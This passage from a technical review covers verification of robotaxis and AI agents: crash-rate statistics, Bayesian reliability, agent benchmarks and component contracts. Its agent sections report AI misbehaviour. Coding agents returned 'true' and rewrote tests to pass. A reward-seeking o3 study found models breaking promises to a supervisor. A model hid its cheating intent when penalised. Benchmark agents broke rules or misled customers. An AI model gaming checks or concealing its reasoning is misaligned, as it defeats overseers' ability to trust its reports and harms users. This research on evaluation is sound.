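Robotaxis may also add traffic. With an injury-crash rate at 18% of the human rate, 100 robotaxi miles cause as many injury crashes as 18 human-driven miles. If those 100 miles replace fewer than 18 human-driven miles, perhaps because most passengers would otherwise have taken a train, injury crashes rise even when the increase in total driving is tiny. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% before crashes rose overall.

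### When the system changes

Waymo's total combines every software version it has used without a driver. The company explains that dividing the data would make the results less certain, and that recent driving makes up most of the distance. Subtracting the March figures from the June ones shows how much certainty is lost. In those three months the cars had about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 before. The 95% interval for the new figure is roughly 0.35 to 0.77, so nobody can tell whether the newer software is better. (Late or corrected reports may account for part of the change.)

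A quarter is long enough to expose a very bad release. Cars that caused serious-injury crashes at the human rate would have caused about 11 in the quarter's 50.7 million miles, while Waymo's cars caused three in five times that distance. A release that only doubled Waymo's own rate would probably go unnoticed in a quarter.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only for the version that engineers tested, and it requires some driving on the road for every new version. Stricter rules make updates more expensive, so a builder might put off a repair that would prevent crashes. It would be more sensible to base the amount of new evidence on the change. A new menu on the passenger's screen needs very little, but a retrained detector needs more because its behavior can change in ways nobody intended.

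Systems that learn in use are even harder to verify. *Shifting paradigms in verification and validation of AI-enabled systems* (2021) points out that current methods assume a system's behaviour will stay the same throughout its life. If a car adjusted itself after every trip, each trip would test a different version of it. Builders can avoid this by collecting data from the fleet but releasing what the system has learned in numbered versions.

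Slow evidence makes both problems worse. Waymo has to request police reports to find out whether an injury was serious, and it lists a crash as "unknown" until the report arrives. If an outcome takes a year to become clear and the builder updates the software every month, the evidence always applies to a version about twelve updates old.

### What Bayesian methods can carry over

Bayesian statistics lets an assessor reuse part of the old evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate based on earlier knowledge, and updates it as new data arrive.

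A simple approach is to discount old driving. Suppose the previous version covered 40 million km without touching a pedestrian, and engineers count each of those kilometres as half a new one. The new version then starts with 20 million km and needs 10 million more to reach 30 million. The same approach works for a move to a new city. But the factor of one half is a judgement about how similar the versions or cities are. If the update introduced a new fault, the right factor could be zero, and the calculation would not reveal the fault.

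Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a limited belief, and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any driving, that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly a tenth and the other 10% just above the human rate. If θ is the initial confidence, r the human rate and n the number of miles without a death, the odds that the car is safer than human drivers become

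θ/(1 − θ) × e^(0.9 × r × n)

For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1.

| Confidence before driving | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

An assessor who has good reasons to be 90% sure beforehand that the system meets the target needs little more than a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, while one who is only 50% sure needs slightly more than the full distance. The reduction therefore comes entirely from what the assessor already knew, for example from scenario tests or an earlier version of the system. If the 90% was not justified, part of the conclusion isn't either.

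Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, cited in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), extend the method to software changes by using safe driving before an update to support a claim about driving after it. This requires some confidence that the update was an improvement, which would be misplaced if there were an unnoticed fault.

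The calculation above also treats each mile as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop this assumption and find that unless assessors are confident enough at the start, a good test record will eventually make them less confident. In some cases, a record with no failures even gives less confidence than one with a few. A possible reason is that a car repeating the same easy trip would also produce a long run of successes. They also find that each failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

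Poor records can also mislead an assessor. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by not braking when it should. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor might try to be cautious about the missing detail and still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Engineers should therefore decide what to record before they start collecting driving data.

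Wach, Krometis and colleagues (2022), in *Pairing Bayesian Methods and Systems Theory to Enable Test and Evaluation*, want to use a prototype's test results to build confidence in the finished product. They placed a cheap drone and a more expensive one side by side, had the same software detect passing cars through both cameras, and used success with the cheaper drone as evidence about the other. Their data set is small, and they did not test whether results from filming cars on a street carry over to the system's intended use, finding attackers in a field.

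### Hard braking and near misses

Engineers can also count surrogate measures, which are frequent events, usually hard braking and near misses, that they expect to rise and fall with crashes. In the 100-Car Study, which recorded ordinary drivers in the United States for about a year, near-crashes outnumbered crashes by roughly ten to one. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) found that crashes and near-crashes were strongly related in those recordings. Simons-Morton and colleagues (2012) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers for 18 months. The rate of hard braking, sharp turns and similar events had a correlation of 0.60 with the rate of crashes and near-crashes combined. Most of those were near-crashes, so the correlation is weaker evidence about crashes.

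These studies are about people, and the relation may not hold for automated cars. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, the 183 injury crashes involving Waymo's cars would imply about 10 serious ones, but there were three. In this case the surrogate would have made the cars look more dangerous than they were.

Surrogate measures, such as counts of hard braking and near misses, can understate danger. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, it doesn't brake hard and its own log records no near miss, so its surrogate measures can look excellent until it hits somebody. This is more worrying than the opposite error, in which ghost braking adds hard braking when there was no danger in front of the car. Surrogates are most useful for comparing two versions of the same car on the same streets, provided that the count of near misses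 doesn't depend only on the car's own detector.

### Deploying in stages

If nobody can verify a very low rate before the first driverless trip, a company can start with limited driving and expand as the evidence grows. Waymo first drives a new type of vehicle with a specialist on board. In a new city, it carries employees without a specialist before it admits the public. In Houston, it accepted riders from a list in February 2026 and opened to everyone in August.

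A simple calculation supports this approach. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the rate (a flat prior) and a car then drives n km without an event, the chance that it will drive another m km without one is

n / (n + m)

After 1 million km without an event, the chance of driving another 100,000 km without one is 91%. For another 1 million km it is 50%, and for 10 million it is 9%. A clean record therefore justifies a modest extension much better than a tenfold one. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a more careful version of this calculation by Bishop and colleagues. It conservatively estimates the chance of safe operation over a limited future period and updates the estimate as evidence arrives.

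Each stage should resemble the next as closely as possible. Employees may travel at different times and to different places from the public, which changes the mix of driving. A specialist on board changes the system, because the record then covers the car and the specialist together. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done if the specialist had not intervened, but the result depends on how the simulation models other road users' reactions.

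The main objection to staged deployment is ethical, because it measures a risk by exposing people to it, including pedestrians who have no chance to refuse. Human supervision does not always prevent harm. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle with a human operator struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Teoh and colleagues also mention a federal investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries.

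One reply is that people face risk from human drivers anyway. If a car is as safe as a human driver, 275 million miles of testing will lead to about three deaths, the same number human drivers would cause over that distance. If it is ten times as dangerous, the first death will come after about 9 million miles on average, and a company that stops then avoids most of the harm that the full test would have caused. Waymo also cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

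That study assumes the cars are already safer, which the first stage is supposed to test. It can justify expanding a service with a good record, but not starting one. Before the first driverless trip, the company needs enough evidence from scenarios, simulation and supervised driving to expect no increase in risk. By then it should also have committed to the number and kind of events that would make it stop, because a company with paying passengers has reasons to dismiss bad results.

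Outsiders need to be able to check that a system meets the required outcome. US companies that run driverless cars have to report crashes, but not how far the cars drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, considers the present system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

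## How are AI software agents specified and graded by outcomes?

A robotaxi company needs millions of miles to measure a rare outcome. An AI agent that handles refunds finishes a task in minutes, and testers can restore the database and run the same task again. They can therefore easily count ordinary successes and failures, but they still need many attempts to find rare, serious mistakes.

Agents built on language models can reach the same result in different ways. If a refund needs five lookups that can happen in any order, there are 120 acceptable sequences, and the conversation with the customer can vary even more. A specification that prescribed one sequence would reject the other 119. Testers therefore commonly use final-state grading, in which they check the result, such as a database entry or a piece of code, and ignore the steps that produced it.

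### A refund task in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used early test of this kind, built at the software company Sierra. The agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. It gets a written policy and a set of tools, which are small programs that read or change a database. The shop version has 1,000 orders, 15 tools and 115 tasks. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the agent can't see.

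In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64, so the agent should record the return and change nothing else. Its messages must also contain both numbers. The score is

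success = (database matches) × (messages contain the required facts)

where each factor is 0 or 1. The agent may ask two questions or ten, and look up the bottle before or after the chair.

This comparison needs each task to have a single correct final state, so Yao and colleagues tested each task with an agent and rewrote the customer's instructions until they found no more ambiguity.

They also acknowledge that the final database state doesn't capture everything. An agent that recorded the return without asking the customer to confirm it would break the policy and still pass. If the policy requires the agent to refuse a request, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass the database check. A database entry doesn't show whether the money reached the customer's account, which is the outcome she wants.

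### Success on every attempt

An agent may handle a request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. To measure this, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, they estimate it for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With three successes in four attempts, C(3, 2) / C(4, 2) = 3/6, so pass^2 is 50%.

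If an agent has a 90% chance of success at each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An average of 90% over many tasks doesn't show whether the failures are spread across tasks or concentrated in a few. If an agent always solves nine tasks in ten and always fails the rest, its pass^8 is also 90%.

Real agents fall between these cases. GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 experiments, solved 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt and just under 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 2% on all eight, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. However, the chance that it would correctly serve eight different customers with randomly chosen tasks was about 2%.

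*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 fail about equally often, but Astra's failures are concentrated in particular tasks. A company could try to identify those tasks and give them to people. Kimi-K3 is more likely to fail a task it has completed before, so somebody has to check more of its results. Checking can make an unreliable agent useful. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, which helps if a person can recognise the successful attempt and discard the others before they change any real records.

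### Recent scores and faulty tests

Leading models now routinely score above 80% on τ-bench's older tasks, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, which describes harder tests set in a bank. The agent must find the relevant rules among 698 documents, and a typical task draws on about 19 of them. In a ranking that predates GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 led with 37.4% on one attempt and 20.6% on all four. At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 25.5% on one attempt. Sierra gives that model's score on all four attempts as 9.3%, while the research paper, *τ-Knowledge* (2026), reports a best of 13.4%, so reliability has either more than doubled or risen by about half, depending on which figure is used.

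As scores rise, mistakes in the test account for a larger share of the remaining failures. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) translated τ-bench into Japanese and found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer's instructions don't say which of several payment cards to use, so the agent can match the expected database only by luck. On the six airline tasks it repaired, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 28% to 78%, although the change of language may also have affected the score.

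Yano and colleagues found a worse fault in the scoring. If an agent returned an empty reply, τ-bench's program treated it as a technical problem, retried up to three times and then left the attempt out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its 150 airline attempts with empty replies and still scored 93.3%. When empty and malformed replies were counted as failures, it scored 28.7%.

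### Software written from scenarios

Some companies now apply the same approach to building software. People write down what a program should achieve and how customers will use it, and agents write the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes this method at StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can access which computer systems. The rules of McCarthy's three-person team forbade people from writing or reviewing code.

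The agents soon took shortcuts. A program that always returns "true" passes a narrow test without doing anything useful, and an agent that can edit the tests can also change them to match faulty code. McCarthy's team responded by writing scenarios, which are complete stories of a person using the software, and often storing them outside the code. He compares them to the data that machine learning engineers hold back from training. A language model then judges each run, and the team calculates

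satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user / all runs

The team had agents build working copies of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Like simulated streets, these copies can differ from what they simulate, and a copy built from a service's public documentation may not reproduce how the real service behaves when it fails.

The evidence that the method works is thin. Willison saw working demonstrations in October 2025, three months after the team formed, and likened the withheld scenarios to testing by an outside quality team (*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, 2026). McCarthy reports no defect rates or comparison with human-reviewed software. A demonstration can show that the agents produce working software, but not how often it fails or whether an attacker could bypass it, which matters a great deal for access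 control.

Willison also questions the cost. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that if similar models write and judge the code, both may miss the same faults. It also asks who would be liable for a failure in code that nobody had read. StrongDM could check the model's judgments by asking people to judge a random sample of runs and publishing how often they agree with the model. It would also need to replace the scenarios regularly, as is done with withheld driving scenarios, because the agents keep revising the program until its satisfaction score rises.

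Test material can also reach agents by accident. Princeton HAL removed one set of results from *TAU-bench Airline*, its public ranking of agents, in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

### Passing a check and doing the job

Even when an agent's work passes its tests without cheating, it may not be usable. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, an agent writes a patch (a proposed change to the code), and a program tests it. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them.

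The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem.

Maintainers are inconsistent judges too. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written patches that the projects had already adopted. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the models' test scores.

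METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. Each had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had found the same problem on 18 larger tasks, where working code often lacked adequate tests or documentation. The people who maintain the code need both, but a program that only runs the patch doesn't check for them.

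Some work has no adequate automatic check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, searched the literature, repaired computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

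The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the best ones after small, weak experiments and presented the negative results as findings. AI reviewers that the agents consulted as they worked found many of the same faults as the human graders. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running the better experiments they needed. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both of their papers exceeded the page limit they had been given.

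Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Repeating one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the agents' records, so these failures, unlike the program that always returns "true", were not caused by cheating. An engineering step usually produces a signal of success, such as a program that runs, but deciding whether an experiment is good enough to settle a question takes judgement, and the agents' judgement was poor.

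### When the grader becomes the target

A test result is a proxy measure, which people use in place of the outcome they want. Specification gaming means satisfying the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose, as the program that always returns "true" does. The risk increases when developers train a model on the same kind of check they use to grade it, because training then strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. Li and colleagues used their checks as training rewards and raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on their business tasks from 51.7% to 60.8%. But a higher score alone can't show whether a model has become better at the work or better at satisfying the checks.

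*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does what its grader rewards. Such models behave identically as long as developers and grader agree, so the researchers trained two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents in which the two disagree. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

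| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader much more strongly than the early one did. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

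These versions of o3 came from a training run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The experiments also mainly covered coding, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Still, the result weakens the case for relying on withheld tests, because a model that behaves well whenever a task looks like a graded test could pass both published and withheld tests but behave differently in ordinary use. Some AI agents have also searched for information about how their work was scored.

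### Constraints on means

Supporters of outcome-based specification can reply that these failures arise because the outcomes were specified incompletely. If people care how an agent reaches a result, they argue, the specification should also limit the means, just as a limit on collisions needs a limit on needless braking. Li and colleagues do part of this by rejecting any attempt that makes extra changes to the database. An agent that orders the replacement card a customer asked for but also files an unrequested fraud claim would therefore fail. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that manage customer records, also checks the order of actions and whether the agent did anything forbidden.

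Checks on the final database can't catch violations that leave it unchanged. For example, an agent that reads another customer's address and then does its task correctly leaves the same database as an agent that does the task without reading the address. Graders need a log of the agent's actions to tell the two apart.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined such logs for three models on τ-bench and called a success corrupt if the agent had broken a rule or misled the customer. Between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the type of task. Once they excluded these, no model succeeded on all four attempts in more than 24% of tasks. Before the exclusion, GPT-5 had done so in 58% of the shop tasks.

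These figures depend on which rules count and on the judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under test. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with perfect scores on a later version of τ-bench, and found that 48 had broken at least one procedural rule. But the most common violation across all the runs in the study was sending the customer a message and using a tool in the same turn, which most customers would never notice. A count that gives this the same weight as an unconfirmed refund is a poor measure of how much harm an agent does.

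### Grading results or grading steps

Researchers compared outcome and process supervision in mathematics before they applied them to agents. Outcome supervision rewards a model for a correct final answer, and process supervision rewards each correct step. Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that on school-level word problems, both methods produced about the same share of correct answers, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. But models trained only on final answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning, unless the researchers added a reward model that imitated step-by-step feedback.

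Lightman and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems. They generated many solutions to each problem and had a trained grader choose one. A grader trained on judgements of individual steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. The step judgements came from humans, and about 800,000 were needed, whereas a program can easily check final answers against the answer key.

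Later work clarified the drawbacks of grading a model's steps. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had tried step-by-step rewards for its R1 model and abandoned them. Its researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and the model could learn to exploit the grader. The same year, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating, so its reasoning became less informative.

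For agents, small errors in judging steps also add up. Suppose a judge wrongly objects to 2% of correct steps, and a task takes 20 steps. If the errors are independent, a faultless run passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the judge would reject about a third of faultless runs. Customer service also lacks the standard that mathematics has for whether a step follows from the last one, and a judge that expects one particular route will reject good alternatives. Li and colleagues dropped tasks from their test if the check depended on the agent's sequence of tool calls.

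It therefore makes sense to grade the final state and to add a short list of prohibited actions, such as charging a customer without permission, with a reason for each. Developers can also grade individual steps in detail to find out why an agent failed, since an occasional wrong objection does little damage in diagnosis. Some prohibitions don't need a grader because the tools enforce them. In τ-bench, for example, the payment tool refuses any card that is not in the customer's profile, so the agent can't break that rule however it was trained.

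## Can evidence about components still support claims about the whole?

If a payment tool refuses unknown cards, testers can rule out the agent paying with one through it, without watching the agent. Defenders of decomposition want to combine many such facts to support a claim about the whole system.

Their best argument is that component evidence takes less testing. The example car's builder needs 30 million km without a contact to verify its limit, and has to start again after any change to the braking or steering software. If the evidence is about components, a new detector needs new tests, but the old brake tests still count. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) stress this advantage for learned components, which developers retrain often. Component tests can also cover rare events more easily. A supplier can apply a brake thousands of times on a test bench, while a car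 on the road may need full braking only a few times a year.

These results support a claim about the car only if engineers have a sound rule for combining them.

### Assumptions and guarantees

A contract for a component is a pair of statements (A, G), where A is what the component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees. The component meets its contract if G is true whenever A is true (A ⇒ G), so the contract requires nothing when A is false.

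| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight, a speed of at most 50 km/h, and a pedestrian who comes into view at least 25 m away | A report within 0.3 s |
| Decision software | A report within 0.3 s | A request for full braking 0.1 s later |
| Brakes | A request for full braking, and dry asphalt | Braking at 8 m/s² after 0.2 s |

To compose these contracts, engineers check whether some component's guarantee satisfies each assumption. The detector's guarantee satisfies the decision software's assumption, and the decision software's guarantee satisfies one of the brakes' two assumptions. No component guarantees the daylight, the speed, the 25 m distance or the dry asphalt, so these become assumptions of the whole car. The earlier table of component requirements also depended on a dry road, but a builder could easily overlook that dependence, which composition makes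 part of the car's contract.

One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Brakes that reach 8 m/s² after only 0.15 s, on damp or dry roads, meet a contract that refines the one in the table, so a carmaker can fit them without repeating the argument. A contract for stronger brakes that work only when warm doesn't refine it. The composed contract must also refine the requirement on the car. It does here, because the car stops within 20.4 m and the requirement allows 25 m.

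### Adding up the chances of failure

A detector can't promise to report every pedestrian, so its contract needs a probability. Suppose that, within the assumed conditions, perception breaks its contract in at most 0.001 of encounters with pedestrians and braking does so in at most 0.0001. The decision software always meets its contract. The car can fail only if at least one component breaks its contract, so it fails in at most

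0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011

of encounters. This sum, known as a union bound, doesn't require the two kinds of failure to be independent. If they tend to occur together, fewer encounters are affected in total. Correlated errors within the detector still matter, so the 0.001 has to count encounters and not frames.

Now suppose that 2% of encounters fall outside the assumed conditions, perhaps because of rain, and nobody knows how the car behaves there. The bound has to allow for failure in all of them:

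0.98 × 0.0011 + 0.02 × 1 ≈ 0.021

About 95% of this figure comes from the 2%.

| Change | New bound |
|---|---|
| Perception becomes ten times as reliable | 0.020 |
| Only 1% of encounters fall outside the conditions | 0.011 |
| Tests show that the car fails in at most a tenth of the encounters outside | 0.003 |

A year of improvements to the detector would hardly change the bound, while a few weeks of tests in the rain could reduce it a great deal. The 2% is an estimate, and if the true share is 4%, the bound rises to 0.041. The bound is an upper limit, so the car may handle most wet roads well, but evidence about components cannot show that because the components' contracts don't apply on wet roads.

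### Tests, proofs and assumptions in one claim

ScenicProver, the tool that Vin and colleagues built on the Scenic language, automates this reasoning. It takes simulated tests, machine-checked proofs, and assumptions with user-assigned probabilities, combines them by fixed rules, and prints a tree of the evidence behind the final claim.

In the main case study, a car must keep a minimum distance from the car ahead. A radar, a laser and a learned camera system each estimate the distance, and the car uses the middle value of the three. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. Nobody guarantees the camera's accuracy. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser estimates are accurate, so the middle value must be too, because it is either one of those two or lies between them. The team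 proved this in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and so needed no simulation for the 35% of situations in which both conditions hold. It could use all eight hours of its simulation time on the other 65%.

In another case study, a drone flies along a wall in wind, and its sensors' rated conditions hold in 53% of scenes.

| Case | Bound from testing the whole system | Bound with guarantees and proofs | Confidence |
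|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

The bounds are lower limits on the chance that the system meets its requirement. For the car, 15 minutes of simulation with the guarantees gave a higher bound than eight hours without them. The drone's improvement is about what one would expect. If testing puts an upper limit of 0.39% on the failure rate, and only 47% of scenes need testing, the limit across all scenes falls to about 0.18%.

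The improvement depends on the suppliers' guarantees being true. If the drone's sensors broke their guarantees in only 0.4% of the untested scenes, and the drone failed each time, that would add about 0.21 percentage points of failures and cancel the gain. The sensors in the study were simple models that add errors to the true distance or position, and Vin and colleagues claim soundness only for the simulated system. The car's bound still allows a violation in about one run in 18. More simulation could raise the bound, but never above 99%, because the team assumed the brakes meet their contract with that probability.

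Confidence also falls as the argument depends on more pieces of evidence. The car's 99.8% comes from multiplying the confidence in two pieces, each at 99.9%. Ten pieces at 99% each would give about 90%. This calculation treats the pieces as independent, but a fault in a shared simulator would affect every test run in it.

The time needed to write proofs used to be a strong practical objection to this approach. The team wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time. For the drone, a system of similar complexity, the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote them in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof and rejects any that are faulty, but a badly chosen contract could still go undetected.

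### Contracts for learned vision

A learned vision system usually comes without a supplier's guarantee, so engineers have to work one out. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) fits a guarantee, called a perception contract, to sampled estimates for which the true position is known, then checks it against the requirement on the whole vehicle. The contract gives a range of permitted estimates for each true position. The vision system's actual estimates must fall within that range (conformance), and the vehicle must meet its requirement whichever permitted estimates it receives (correctness). Widening the range makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

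The team tested the method on a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera and must stay inside a narrowing corridor. Their algorithm starts with a broad set of lighting conditions and removes those that prevent it from proving a safe landing. After 12 rounds it had produced an operational design domain that few engineers would have drawn by hand. The domain excluded most very dim and very bright light, as well as a patch of nearly normal light in which glare from the sun hid the runway markings, but it included some dim conditions in which the sun helped.

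All 30 simulated landings within the remaining conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 outside them did not. The algorithm had therefore found a real boundary, but 30 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%. Only 92.4% of the sampled estimates conformed to the contract, so the proof holds for a somewhat better vision system than the real one. One of the 30 landings left the region the proof predicted, though it stayed safe. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a later paper, has the same limitation because it also checks conformance only against data.

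The taxiway study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, takes the network's errors as given and calculates their effect. Like Badithela and colleagues' method for the braking car, it starts from a confusion matrix, in this case for Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet. It then calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn too far. The network's size does not affect this calculation, which took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. But when the researchers also allowed for uncertainty in the error rates, the calculation could not cover more than four steps within two hours.

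That analysis assumes that future images will resemble the 11,108 in the sample, which could be false at a new airport. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check. They estimate a range for each error rate in the old environment and calculate the lowest probability of safety that those ranges allow. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely its error rates are to lie within the old ranges. The result is a claim with two probabilities, such as "we are 90% sure that the aircraft stays on the taxiway at least 99% of the time" (invented numbers).

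Peper and colleagues combine the confidence values for all the vehicle's possible states by taking the median, because a few states with little data would make the lowest value uselessly low. However, the median can stay high even if the error rates have changed in nearly half the states. On a taxiway, those could include the outermost positions, where mistakes matter most. It would be safer to report the lowest confidence among the dangerous states and collect more data there.

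### From a hazard to an accuracy score

AMLAS, the York method for arguing that learned components are safe, starts with the hazards of the whole system. Engineers decide how much of the protection against each hazard the learned component must provide. They turn this into requirements for the component's performance and its robustness to changing conditions, then into requirements for the training data. At each step they record evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. SMIRK's developers used this method to derive their numerical targets from the hazards of missed pedestrians and ghost braking.

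In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) consider the guidance too general on how to find the numbers. They work through the example of a car keeping to the centre of its motorway lane.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Leaves the safe part of the road with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Misjudges the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for over 143 consecutive frames with a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
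| Trained model | Has an accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |

The paper gives a reason for each step, so readers can find the weak steps. It first calculates that accuracy must be at least 0.973, then relaxes this to 0.889 to account for protection elsewhere in the car and for validation results. The lower threshold permits about four times as many errors. The paper leaves the full derivation for later work.

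The stricter figure also depends on how long errors are assumed to last. If errors in different frames were independent, a model with an accuracy of 0.889 would fail 143 times in a row with a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁶. If every error lasted for the whole stretch, no realistic accuracy would be enough. The 0.973 figure comes from an intermediate case in which the probability of an error starts at 2.7% and grows by 5% with each frame. That probability would pass 100% after about 75 frames, which is impossible. If it were capped at 100%, an initial error rate of about 24% would be acceptable under the same rule.

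Accuracy is therefore a poor way to express this requirement. The team also limits the number of consecutive frames without a detected lane marking, which is closer to what makes the car drift. Another requirement limits the mean squared error of the detected markings to 0.66 m. But squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m, which is more than the car can tolerate. Traceability makes such mistakes much easier to find, though it doesn't prevent them.

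### Test harnesses

Engineers usually measure accuracy on stored images, without a car. In *Enabling SE for AI with Test and Evaluation Harnesses for Learning Systems*, Cody presents an alternative, a test harness he developed with Peter Beling and Laura Freeman in 2022. It takes in the states of the learned model, the subsystem around it, the whole system and the environment, and returns an evaluation. For the braking car, the harness could record speed and road grip with each image. It would then count it as a failure if the car was travelling at 50 km/h and did not detect a pedestrian 25 m away, but not if it was travelling at 20 km/h and briefly missed one 60 m away.

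Cody wants to flatten the V-model by testing learned systems on system outcomes instead of component outputs, so that developers would learn how a new model affects the car before they install it. They would still be testing the component, but they would judge it using D and R, as Badithela and colleagues did in their calculations for one controller. Cody notes that engineers have yet to develop standard designs for the test harnesses this requires.

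### Noticing when an assumption fails

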